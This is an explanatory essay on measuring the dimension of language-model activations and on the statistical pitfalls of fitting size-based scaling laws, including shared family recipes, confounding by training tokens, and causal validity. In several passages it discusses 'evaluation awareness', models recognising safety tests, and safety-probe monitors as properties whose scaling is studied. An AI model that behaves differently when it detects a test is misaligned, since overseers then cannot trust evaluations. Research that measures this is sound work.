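A token's activations at one layer are a point in a space with D axes, so many tokens form a cloud of points. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it extends around a typical point. Its effective rank is the number of straight directions that account for most of the variance of the whole cloud. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can move only along the circle, but an effective rank of 2, because the circle lies in a plane.

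The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest one. If the points spread evenly in d dimensions, the chance that this ratio is below x is 1 − x^(−d), so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). The median is 2 for points on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.017 in 40. High dimensions are hard to measure because the ratios cluster just above 1. Two related estimators, MLE and GRIDE, can also use more distant neighbours.

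Effective rank is computed from the variances λ along the cloud's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they carry. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and p is a component's share of their total. The table shows what several formulas give for a made-up cloud with variances of 8, 1 and 1, alongside the values that *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports for a real model of width 2,496.

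| Measure | Formula | Invented cloud | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλ / largest λ | 1.25 | 40 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 1.5 | 398 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ p·ln p) | 1.9 | not reported |
| Components for 90% of variance | count | 2 | 1,131 |
| Components for 99% of variance | count | 3 | 2,099 |

The same activations have anywhere from 40 to 2,099 dimensions, depending on the formula. Two different formulas can even share a name. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) applies the entropy formula to singular values rather than to variances. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so this change would raise the entropy rank of the invented cloud from 1.9 to 2.6.

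### Small changes in intrinsic dimension

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of six models at every layer, from about 1,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. These are the highest values for each model, leaving out the embedding layer:

| Family | Sizes | TwoNN | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 1.5 billion | 19.2, 20.2 | 23.1, 27.0 |
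| OPT | 125 million, 1.3 billion | 19.5, 20.9 | 25.0, 29.1 |
| Pythia | 160 million, 1 billion | 21.7, 22.1 | 27.0, 29.8 |

A log-log fit to the six TwoNN values has an exponent of 0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.08) and an R² of 0.20. For MLE, the exponent is 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) and R² is 0.60. Both intervals include zero, but in every family the larger model has the higher value with both estimators, so there may be slow growth. Mabrok describes the model sizes as spanning two orders of magnitude, but the largest is only 12 times the size of the smallest.

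R² measures how much better a fitted line matches the data than their average does, so a property that doesn't change with model size gets an R² near zero however precisely researchers measure it. The low R² for TwoNN therefore doesn't mean the measurements are poor. Anyone who screens internal properties by R² will tend to overlook the constant ones.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension at the last token of multiple-choice questions and simple reasoning prompts in 28 models with widths from 768 to 4,096. They found values between about 5 and 37 regardless of model size. This is weaker evidence of a flat trend than it seems, because the largest width is 5.3 times the smallest while the estimates vary more than sevenfold, so even a dimension proportional to width could fit inside that range. They also report that in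 larger models the dimension tends to peak at an earlier layer and end lower, so a fit of peak dimension against model size could have a different slope from a fit of last-layer dimension.

A third set of estimates does grow with model size, though slowly. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) applied MLE to final-layer activations on The Pile, a large collection of text. The dimension rose from 15.6 in a model with 410 million parameters to 20.0 in one with 12.8 billion, which is an exponent of 0.07. The paper treats the dimension, d, as a property of the text and uses it to predict that the loss on unseen text falls with an exponent of 2/d in model size. For the same text, that exponent would be 0.13 using the smaller model's estimate of d and 0.10 using the larger model's. The estimate also fell with input length,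 from 15.9 for very short sequences to 12.9 at around 1,024 tokens.

### Effective rank grows with width

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both kinds of dimension on the same activations. They ran 17-word sequences from The Pile through seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, took the last token's activations and averaged the results over layers. They then fitted straight lines to dimension against width.

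| Measure | Increase per 1,000 units of width | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 99% of variance | 812 | 0.999 |
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | 1.7 | 0.91 |

Both fits would look convincing in a paper, although one slope is 470 times the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is robust to width, which is true in absolute terms. But across Pythia's widths, from 128 to 5,120, the fitted line rises by nearly 9, and the dimension is only on the order of 10. An exponent measures proportional change, so by that standard the growth on The Pile isn't negligible.

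The slopes also depend on the text. On sentences generated from a fixed grammar, intrinsic dimension showed no significant trend. The number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance still grew, but by only 357 to 460 per 1,000 units of width. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words, it grew by more than 600 per 1,000 units, and intrinsic dimension showed a small but significant upward trend.

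The 99% cut-off caused a problem in one model, Pythia 160M. A few coordinates in its middle layers had extremely large values, so fewer than 50 components were enough to reach the cut-off on shuffled sentences. The participation ratio was lower than the intrinsic dimension, which should be impossible, so Lee and colleagues didn't interpret it.

### Different inputs and a biased estimator

The studies took their activations from different places, and Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* how much this can matter. They collected 10,000 activations for nouns in context and varied the number of different nouns. GRIDE estimates dimension by comparing a point's distances to two of its neighbours, the farther of which is the k-th nearest. With few nouns, both neighbours are usually the same noun in other sentences,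 so the estimate describes how one word varies with context. With many nouns, the neighbours are different words, so the estimate describes how the vocabulary is arranged.

The switch begins at 10,000/k nouns, or 78 when k is 128. Adding nouns lowers the estimate until that point and raises it afterward. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order reversed once Osman and colleagues matched the number of different words and their frequency. They found the switch at the predicted point in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so it wouldn't by itself create a size trend among models given the same inputs. But because of the switch, estimates from different papers can't safely be plotted on one graph.

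Even the direction of an effect can change with the inputs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the 1,024 tokens of a single prompt as the point cloud and found that shuffling them raised the intrinsic dimension. Lee and colleagues used the last tokens of many sentences and found that shuffling lowered it.

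Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more basic objection. TwoNN and MLE fall far below the true dimension when it is high, and the shortfall grows with the true value, so the estimates could stay near 20 while the true dimension rises. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the estimates don't reliably put layers in the right order, although researchers often treat them as lower bounds that do. Nearly all network layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a solid into a surface but not the reverse, so the true dimension can never increase from one layer to the next. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates go up in the early layers.

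The proof concerns layers within one model, so it doesn't show that comparisons between models are wrong. The estimates may still usefully describe how close neighbouring points are. But a flat curve is poor evidence that the true dimension is the same at every size.

### A size law from the architecture alone

Effective rank has a different problem: a power law in N can follow from the way developers build larger models. A layer consists mostly of matrices that turn D numbers into D numbers, or into a fixed multiple of D. Each matrix has a number of weights proportional to D², so a model with L layers has

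N ∝ L·D².

If depth L stays fixed, width D grows as N^(1/2). If depth grows in proportion to width, then N ∝ D³ and D grows as N^(1/3). More generally, if L grows as D^s, D grows as N^(1/(2 + s)). Any measure proportional to width has the same exponent, whatever the model has learned.

Mabrok's models show how much this exponent varies between families:

| Family | Layers | Width | Exponent of width in N | Exponent of TwoNN peak in N |
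|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 to 48 | 768 to 1,600 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| OPT | 12 to 24 | 768 to 2,048 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Pythia | 12 to 16 | 768 to 2,048 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

GPT-2 has the lowest exponent because its depth grew fourfold, while OPT's doubled and Pythia's grew by a third. Pythia's exponent is slightly above 1/2 because N includes the embeddings, which make up a larger share of the small model. A power law fitted to width across all six models has an exponent of 0.39 and an R² of 0.92, although width is a design choice. A measure equal to 81% of width in every model would have the same exponent and R².

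Dividing the dimension by width, as with the share of neurons that recur across models, removes this effect but can create the opposite one. Mabrok reports that the peak dimension is 2.5% to 2.8% of the width in the small models and 1.0% to 1.3% in the large ones. The percentage falls almost entirely because the large models have wider layers.

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, changed one width at a time to separate the effects of width and depth. They trained Llama-style models from scratch at three base sizes, with eight widths for the feed-forward layers, and measured the effective rank of the activations inside those layers. The intervals below are calculated from the reported R² values, assuming each fit has eight points.

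| Base model | Exponent of entropy rank in width | Exponent of participation ratio in width |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.87 (0.4 to 1.3) | 0.44 (−0.3 to 1.2) |
| 130 million | 1.07 (0.8 to 1.4) | 0.60 (0.2 to 1.0) |
| 250 million | 0.87 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.41 (−0.3 to 1.1) |

Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance, which affect the entropy rank more than the participation ratio. The entropy rank's higher exponent at all three sizes supports this. But the participation ratio's exponents are too uncertain to establish how fast it grows, because at two of the three sizes the interval includes both no growth and growth in proportion to width.

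### Rewriting a model without changing its outputs

A measure can also depend on a model's internal coordinates, which its outputs don't determine. Suppose X holds the activations passed between layers, with one row per token. Multiplying X by a rotation matrix R changes nearly every number in it, but the model's outputs stay the same if the weights that produce and use these activations are rotated to match. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied such rotations to five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and checked which measurements changed.

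Rotating the representations by a matrix R changes their covariance matrix from S to RᵀSR, which has the same eigenvalues. The participation ratio, the entropy rank and the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance therefore stay the same. Rotation also preserves the distances between points, so estimates from TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE don't change either.

Rotating the data can change the count from parallel analysis. This method shuffles each coordinate separately among the tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then counts the leading principal components that have more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled data. Suppose two-dimensional data has a variance of 2 along one line and none across it. If the line lies along the first axis, shuffling leaves the variances at 2 and 0, so no component exceeds its shuffled counterpart and the count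 is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and shuffling gives two components with variances close to 1. The leading component of the unshuffled data still has a variance of 2, so the count is 1.

In Karasan's main comparisons, rotation changed the count for a median of 79% of texts. In a control on four of the models, repeating the shuffle without rotating changed the count for a median of 6%. Another control kept the variances of the principal components the same, and 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed. The main comparisons first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step that depends on the choice of axes. Rotation can therefore also change an effective rank calculated after this step.

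The changes were mostly small, with the median count falling from 39 to 37. They would distort a power law in model size N only if they varied with N. A 5% shift over a tenfold range of sizes would change the exponent by about 0.02, which is small compared with an exponent of 0.4 but as large as the whole trend in Mabrok's TwoNN peaks. Models do differ in how much of their variance lies along a few axes, as the extreme coordinates in Pythia 160M show.

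Inside a feed-forward layer, a general rotation would change the outputs because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but neurons can still be rescaled without changing the outputs. In the Llama-style layers that Jha and Reagen measured, a neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. Doubling the weights of the linear term doubles the activation, and halving the weights applied to that activation restores the output. Repeating this for one neuron would push the participation ratio towards 1 without changing the model's output. Their exponents therefore depend partly on the scale that training happened to give each neuron. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation would remove this dependence and make effective rank more reliable inside layers, although the same step makes it unreliable between layers.

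## Shared training regimes and the claim that size is the cause

Developers who build a bigger model rarely change only its size. They widen its layers, which can by itself produce a power law for effective rank, and they often train it on more text or newer data. Models from one developer also have a lot in common, even when their sizes differ. For both reasons, a property can closely follow a power law in N even if size has no effect on it.

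### A good fit with no effect of size

Take an invented example with six models from three families:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 0.10 for both |
| B | 7 and 13 | 0.20 for both |
| C | 30 and 70 | 0.35 for both |

The proxy varies only between families. With base-10 logarithms, the averages are X̄ = 0.960 and Ȳ = −0.718, and the exponent is b = 0.775/2.243 = 0.35. The squared distances from the line add up to 0.0292 and those from the average add up to 0.297, so R² = 1 − 0.0292/0.297 = 0.90.

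This result is convincing by the usual formulas. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.19 to 0.50, and six points with no underlying relationship would reach such a high R² only about four times in a thousand. The fitted line implies that the proxy rises by 27% with each doubling of N, but the proxy has exactly the same value for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models in family A.

Two problems can produce a fit like this. The levels of the three families may have lined up with their sizes by luck, which is more likely than it looks with only three levels. Or something else that affects the property, such as the quality of the training data, may improve from family to family as the models get bigger. Adding more families would make a chance match less likely, but it wouldn't remove the bias from better data.

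### Six models but three observations

Models in one family share influences that researchers usually don't measure, such as the data mix and the details of later tuning. These influences push the whole family above or below the fitted line. In the example, they completely determine the value, so the second model in each family adds no information about how families differ, and the fit has only three independent observations.

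This makes false trends much more common. Suppose the three levels are random draws from a bell curve, unrelated to size. A standard test at the 5% level, which for six points requires an R² above 0.66, should give a false positive 5% of the time. With these sizes and identical values within each family, it gives one 35% of the time.

Real models in a family are similar rather than identical. A rough guide to how much they count for is

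effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models in the same family. Six models in pairs count as three if ρ is 1 and as four if ρ is 0.5.

The formula is exact for an average, but it is a fair approximation for a slope only when sizes differ mainly between families, as they do here. If every family covers the whole range of sizes, a shared influence moves all of a family's points up or down together and does not change the slope. This is an advantage of fitting one family at a time, as Wu and Wei did for probe error. But their seven Qwen2.5 models count as only one case when generalising to other families.

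Linguists have the same problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) calls independence between languages a very strong assumption that is probably false. It instead uses hierarchical models, which split each language's value into a part shared with its language family and a part specific to that language.

Families of AI models can also be related. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), Meta trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 using outputs from two Llama 3.1 models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. A researcher who lists Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 as two families would be treating related models as independent.

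### Tokens, data and dates

The second problem is confounding, where a third factor influences both model size and the measured property and so makes them correlate. A developer's budget is a likely confounder, since it pays for both more parameters and more text. The amount of text then changes the property, and in a fit against N that change looks like an effect of size.

The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose the property depends on both size and tokens,

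log y = constant + b·log N + c·log D,

and tokens rise with size as D ∝ N^g. Substituting the second relation into the first gives an exponent of b + c·g for a fit against N alone. The special case g = 1 is the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters that Kricheli and colleagues warn about. Only when g or c is zero does the fit recover b.

Developers differ a lot in their choice of g:

| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest model | g |
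|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | About 300 billion at every size | 21,000 to 25 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | About 15 trillion at every size | 1,900 to 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | 2,000 to 520 | 0.64 |

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of models for research, with the same architecture and the same order of training data at every size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used that configuration for new runs of up to 300 billion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for the largest Llama 3.1 model. By the rule C = 6·N·D, this is 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that *AdditiveLLM* gives for Llama 3.

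The figures for Gemma 3 come from Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In this family, the number of training tokens, D, follows a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.64 and an R² of 0.96. If a property grew as D^0.3 and didn't otherwise depend on size, a power-law fit against size across the four models would give an exponent of 0.19 and the same R².

This matters for one of the few results that support a power law for evaluation awareness. The peak scores that Nayan and colleagues reported for three Gemma 3 models fit a power law in size with an R² of 0.99. The same scores fit a power law in training tokens with an exponent of 0.29 and an R² of 0.92. Size fits slightly better, but three points are too few to choose between the two explanations.

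Pooling families can make the problem worse even if g is zero within each family. From a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, size rises 70-fold and the amount of training text rises 50-fold. A plot with Pythia at the small end and Llama at the large end would almost completely confound the effects of size and training text.

Amounts of text are at least public for these families. Other differences are harder to put into a regression:

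- The data can change in kind. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google included audio in the training data of the E2B, E4B and 12B models, but not in that of the 31-billion-parameter model. This may not matter for a probe that reads text, but the models in a family didn't all learn from the same data.
- The data can change in quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) points out that existing laws for loss generally assume a fixed quality, and adds a quality parameter, Q, to the formula. Anyone who wanted to use it for released models would need a value of Q for each of them.
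- Small models may have a teacher. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models on a larger model's probabilities. If the teacher passes on the property under study, distillation raises the small models' values and flattens the slope.

Release date is a convenient proxy for many of these changes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prominent confounder in comparisons of public models. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Researchers could attribute this to better architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data towards the benchmark tasks.

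*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested directly for an effect of release date. It fitted the agreement between models' moral judgments and people's against model size, with an offset for each family. Adding release date did not improve the fit (p = 0.76), but adding whether a model was built for reasoning did (p = 0.007). The release-date result is evidence against a large drift in agreement over time. It is weaker evidence about data quality, which can differ between two models released in the same month.

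König and colleagues also discuss selection bias. Some companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Similar selection could distort fits against size. If developers release a small model only when it is unusually capable, the small models in the sample will be more capable than small models in general, and the slope of any property linked to capability will be too flat. Researchers can also select models themselves, as Chaudhary and colleagues did by leaving out Qwen.

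### An intercept and a slope for each family

The usual remedy for dependence is to fit all the families together while letting each have its own line. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, did this for a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. They wanted to know whether larger models answer more questions correctly when the answer doesn't depend on a country or culture. Leaving out the terms for language and for individual questions, their model is

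log-odds of a correct answer = (β₀ + family offset) + (β₁ + family adjustment)·log N.

The offset lets one family be better than another at every size, and the adjustment lets it improve faster. The regression models both as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates their widths. Romanou and colleagues explain that without these terms, the regression would treat related results as independent and its intervals would be too narrow.

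| Family | Sizes in the fit (billions) | Slope | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by, per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 to 27 | 0.567 | 3.7 |
| Mistral | 7 and 24 | 0.415 | 2.6 |
| Llama | 8 and 70 | 0.340 | 2.2 |
| Qwen | 0.6 to 32 | 0.315 | 2.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 | 0.284 | 1.9 |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 | 0.079 | 1.2 |

The simpler version of the regression has an average slope of 0.34, with a credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.06 to 0.62. The interval is wide despite the large number of questions, mainly because there are only six families and their slopes differ. More questions would narrow it very little.

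*AI Cartography* (2026) extends the idea to scores from many sources. Its regression lets the effect of size vary by benchmark, contributor, deployment type and architecture. The paper argues that a single slope isn't enough to judge a scaling law, and that researchers should also report how much the slope varies and how precisely it carries over to new benchmarks.

These regressions give wider, more realistic intervals, but they don't remove the confounding within a family. Gemma has the steepest slope in the table, and Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text, so we can't tell from the regression how much of the slope comes from the extra text. The Gemma group also includes a 7-billion-parameter model from the first generation, so its models don't all share one training recipe.

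A regression with random family offsets assumes that the offsets are unrelated to size. The three-family example breaks this assumption because the families with bigger models also have higher levels. Even if we specify that 90% of the remaining variance is common to a family, the regression still gives an exponent of 0.13, because it blends the slope of zero within families with the slope between them. Using a separate fixed intercept for each family gives exactly zero, but families with a single model then contribute nothing to the slope.

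A simpler check is to repeat a comparison within model families. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, studied small models compressed to store each weight in about 2.6 bits instead of 16. Many of the compressed models could still use a rare word in a sentence but could no longer define it. Across families, larger models tended to keep more of their definitions (rank correlation 0.72).

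Singh and colleagues note that the models in this correlation differ in family as well as size, so they compared models of different sizes within six families that each use one tokenizer. The larger model was damaged less in five of the six. If size made no difference, a result of at least five out of six would still occur 11% of the time, so the check supports the trend but doesn't establish it. Damage also didn't always decrease with size within a family. In Qwen2.5, it was worst at 1.5 billion parameters, not at 0.5 billion.

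Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built the differences between model families into the scaling law in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used principal component analysis to reduce the standard benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families to three numbers per model. The first number, a kind of general capability, explains nearly 80% of the variation between models.

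Within each family that Ruan and colleagues plotted, this general capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² of at least 0.94. But the slopes range from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for OPT to 0.58 for CodeLlama. They interpret the slope as a family's efficiency in turning compute into capability. They then assume that capability predicts performance on harder tasks in the same way for every family, so they can fit one curve to models from all 21.

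Combining model families gives many more data points and a wider range than any single family has. It still can't isolate the effect of size, because compute is the product of parameters and tokens. Ruan and colleagues also note that their method ignores benchmark questions that leak into the training data and differences in efficiency between models of the same family.

### Size as a cause

König and colleagues define a causal effect as the change in an outcome that a treatment brings about "holding the rest of the recipe fixed". The recipe covers everything a developer controls, including the architecture, the data, the optimizer and the random seed. For size, the definition becomes

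effect = E[y(N₂)] − E[y(N₁)],

where y(N) is the value the property would have if the developer followed the same recipe with N parameters. E is the average over many training runs, since chance affects each one. The effect belongs to a particular recipe. Doubling the size of Pythia might change a property that doubling the size of Gemma leaves alone.

But it isn't obvious what holding the rest of the recipe fixed means, because some parts of it ought to change with size. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that, in a standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as layers get wider. A developer who used the same learning rate for every width would be comparing well-trained small models with badly trained large ones.

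A sensible experiment therefore uses the same rule for setting the learning rate at every model size, rather than the same learning rate. The rule is η = η₀·width^c, where the developer tunes η₀ on small models and c comes from theory. Under one such rule, the maximal update parameterization, the best η₀ for narrow models is also nearly the best for wide ones. König and colleagues call a full set of such rules a scaling recipe.

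Tokens are more troublesome, because there are two reasonable choices and they answer different questions. The developer can give every model the same text, as in Pythia, or can give larger models more of it, as Hoffmann's results recommend. Suppose a property follows y ∝ N^0.1·D^0.2. The exponent in size then depends on the choice:

| How tokens change with size | Exponent in N |
|---|---|
| Same tokens at every size | 0.10 |
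| As in Gemma 3 (g = 0.64) | 0.23 |
| In proportion to size | 0.30 |

All three numbers are correct. We need the first to tell whether extra capacity produces the property. Predicting what will happen when a company builds its next model, with more parameters and more text, requires the exponent for that company's scaling recipe. Chaudhary and colleagues call model capacity a key driver of evaluation awareness, which is a claim about the effect of capacity itself, but for most of their models they could observe only what happened when parameters and text increased together.

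Size is also ambiguous, because a developer can add parameters by widening the layers or by adding more of them. In Wu and Wei's data, width predicted probe error better than the number of layers did, so an experiment that doubled N only by adding layers might give a different exponent from one that doubled it by widening them.

The definition also assumes that changing one model's size doesn't affect the outcome for another, and distillation violates that assumption. If Meta had built a larger or smaller teacher, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 might have turned out differently even at the same size.

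### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow four questions about evidence from the social sciences. In terms of size fits, they are:

- Statistical validity: is the exponent reliable, given how few models there are and how much they vary?
- Internal validity: does the exponent reflect an effect of size, or of something that changes along with it?
- External validity: does the effect hold for other recipes and for larger models?
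- Construct validity: does the proxy measure the property that the claim is about?

Training small models in a controlled way and fitting a law to them gives strong internal validity, because the researcher decides what changes. The main risk is to external validity. König and colleagues observe that researchers who say a scaling law exists are usually claiming external validity across sizes, which they can confirm only by testing larger models.

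Most fits for internal properties use models that other people trained. König and colleagues call this the observational approach and consider internal validity its main weakness. Pooling more families improves the statistics, but the fit then averages over training recipes and may not describe any of them. In Manek's retest of evaluation awareness, for instance, the score fell with size in Gemma 2 and followed no clear trend in Qwen 2.5.

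The table applies the four questions to the cases covered so far.

| Case | Statistical | Internal | External | Construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Strong: dozens or hundreds of runs | Strong if size and tokens vary separately | Good record, but equally good fits can disagree far from the data | Strong: loss is the quantity of interest |
| Evaluation awareness | Weak: 10 to 15 models, no exponent or R² | Weak: mixed families, one left out because of its scores | Weak: two retests found no general power law | Weak: scores don't match what models say when asked |
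| Safety probes | Good for Qwen2.5, with seven sizes | Moderate: one family at a time, no control for width | Good up to 24 times the fitted sizes, in one family | Strong for a monitor's accuracy, weak for what the model uses |
| Recurring neurons | Mixed: three to six points per curve | Good up to 410 million parameters, with tokens held equal | Untested on held-out models, and one vision family is an exception | Moderate: passes tests for chance matches, but accepts weak ones |
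| Factual recall | Strong: 89 models | Weak: many developers, no control for data | Weak for closed models, far beyond the data | Moderate: depends on how the score treats guessing |
| Dimension | Weak to moderate: mostly six or seven models | Good only where researchers varied one width at a time | Weak: the trend changes with the text | Weak: two meanings, and estimators that fall short |

No internal property does well on every criterion. The safety probes have the best forecasts, but Wu and Wei's data can't separate the effect of size from that of width. Dravid and colleagues made no forecasts, but they have the best control for the number of training tokens. Their exponent for recurring neurons settled after about 50 billion tokens, and training a model of fixed size for longer produced no comparable law.

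For factual recall, using 89 models somewhat reduces the effect of chance but does not reduce confounding. If developers of large models also choose richer text, the estimated exponent will be very precise but wrong.

### Forecasts that don't need a cause

One could object that this asks too much of a young science. Simon and colleagues point out that many laws of physics, including Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's, began as regularities in data long before anyone could explain them. Researchers likewise can't yet derive the exponents in laws for training loss from the data and the architecture, but developers rely on these laws to plan expensive training runs. König and colleagues cite one case in which experiments with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model.

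On this view, a forecaster needs a stable relation and can look for its cause later. Kepler could predict the position of Mars without knowing about gravity. But Simon and colleagues caution that most summary statistics of neural networks don't obey a simple, general law, or don't seem to until someone plots them "against the right quantity".

The older laws also applied under conditions that were either specified or stable. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a constant temperature, and the planets kept to their orbits while people used Kepler's laws to make forecasts. Size fits come with no such condition, and developers of AI models change their training recipes every year.

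A calculation shows what such a change can do. Suppose researchers fit a property to models that all had 20 tokens per parameter, and find that it grows as N^0.3. This would happen if only size mattered, and equally if only tokens mattered. Both explanations give the same forecasts for larger models with the same ratio. Now Google releases Gemma 3, with far more text per parameter:

| Gemma 3 model | Tokens per parameter | True value divided by forecast, if only size matters | True value divided by forecast, if only tokens matter |
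|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 12 billion | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 27 billion | 520 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

If tokens are the cause, every forecast is too low by a factor of 2.7 to 4.0. None of these models is unusually large, so a forecaster who worried only about extrapolating to bigger sizes would not expect these errors. A refit to the four new models would give an exponent of 0.19 instead of 0.30, and the old law would appear to have failed for no reason.

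A change like this happened in 2022. Until then, most developers trained large models of any size on about 300 billion tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). A law relating loss to size, fitted to those models, would have predicted a higher loss for a model with 70 billion parameters than for Gopher, which had 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher.

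Their own law for loss explains why the smaller model had a lower loss. Cutting the size to a quarter raises the size term by 60%, but the extra text lowers the token term by 35%. The token term was the larger one, so the total fell. Researchers could have forecast this only if they had varied tokens as well as size.

Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence that forecasts can stay accurate when the training recipe changes, even without a causal account. They fitted curves to weaker models and forecast how stronger ones would do on four tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and forecast the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they used only models with at most a quarter of that compute. Forecasts from the capability scores had mean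 squared errors 3 to 12 times smaller than forecasts from training compute. In May 2024 they published forecasts for models that didn't exist yet. Four months later they tested them on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and report that they held up.

A model's benchmark scores don't cause its skill at three-digit subtraction, but they predict it well because they respond to better data and longer training as well as to size. N measures only size, so it is the same for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens as for one trained on 4 trillion.

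However, the same method works only for models that already exist, because it requires their benchmark scores. Before training, forecasters know only the planned size and the rest of the recipe, and their forecasts need to take both into account.

The cause also matters for decisions in a way it doesn't for forecasts. Suppose a company wants models that are less able to recognise safety tests, and reads that this ability grows with size. It might replace its model with one that has a quarter of the parameters, trained on four times as much text to make up for the lost capability. This works if the ability comes from size, but if it comes from training on more text about AI testing, the smaller model could recognise tests more often than the old one.
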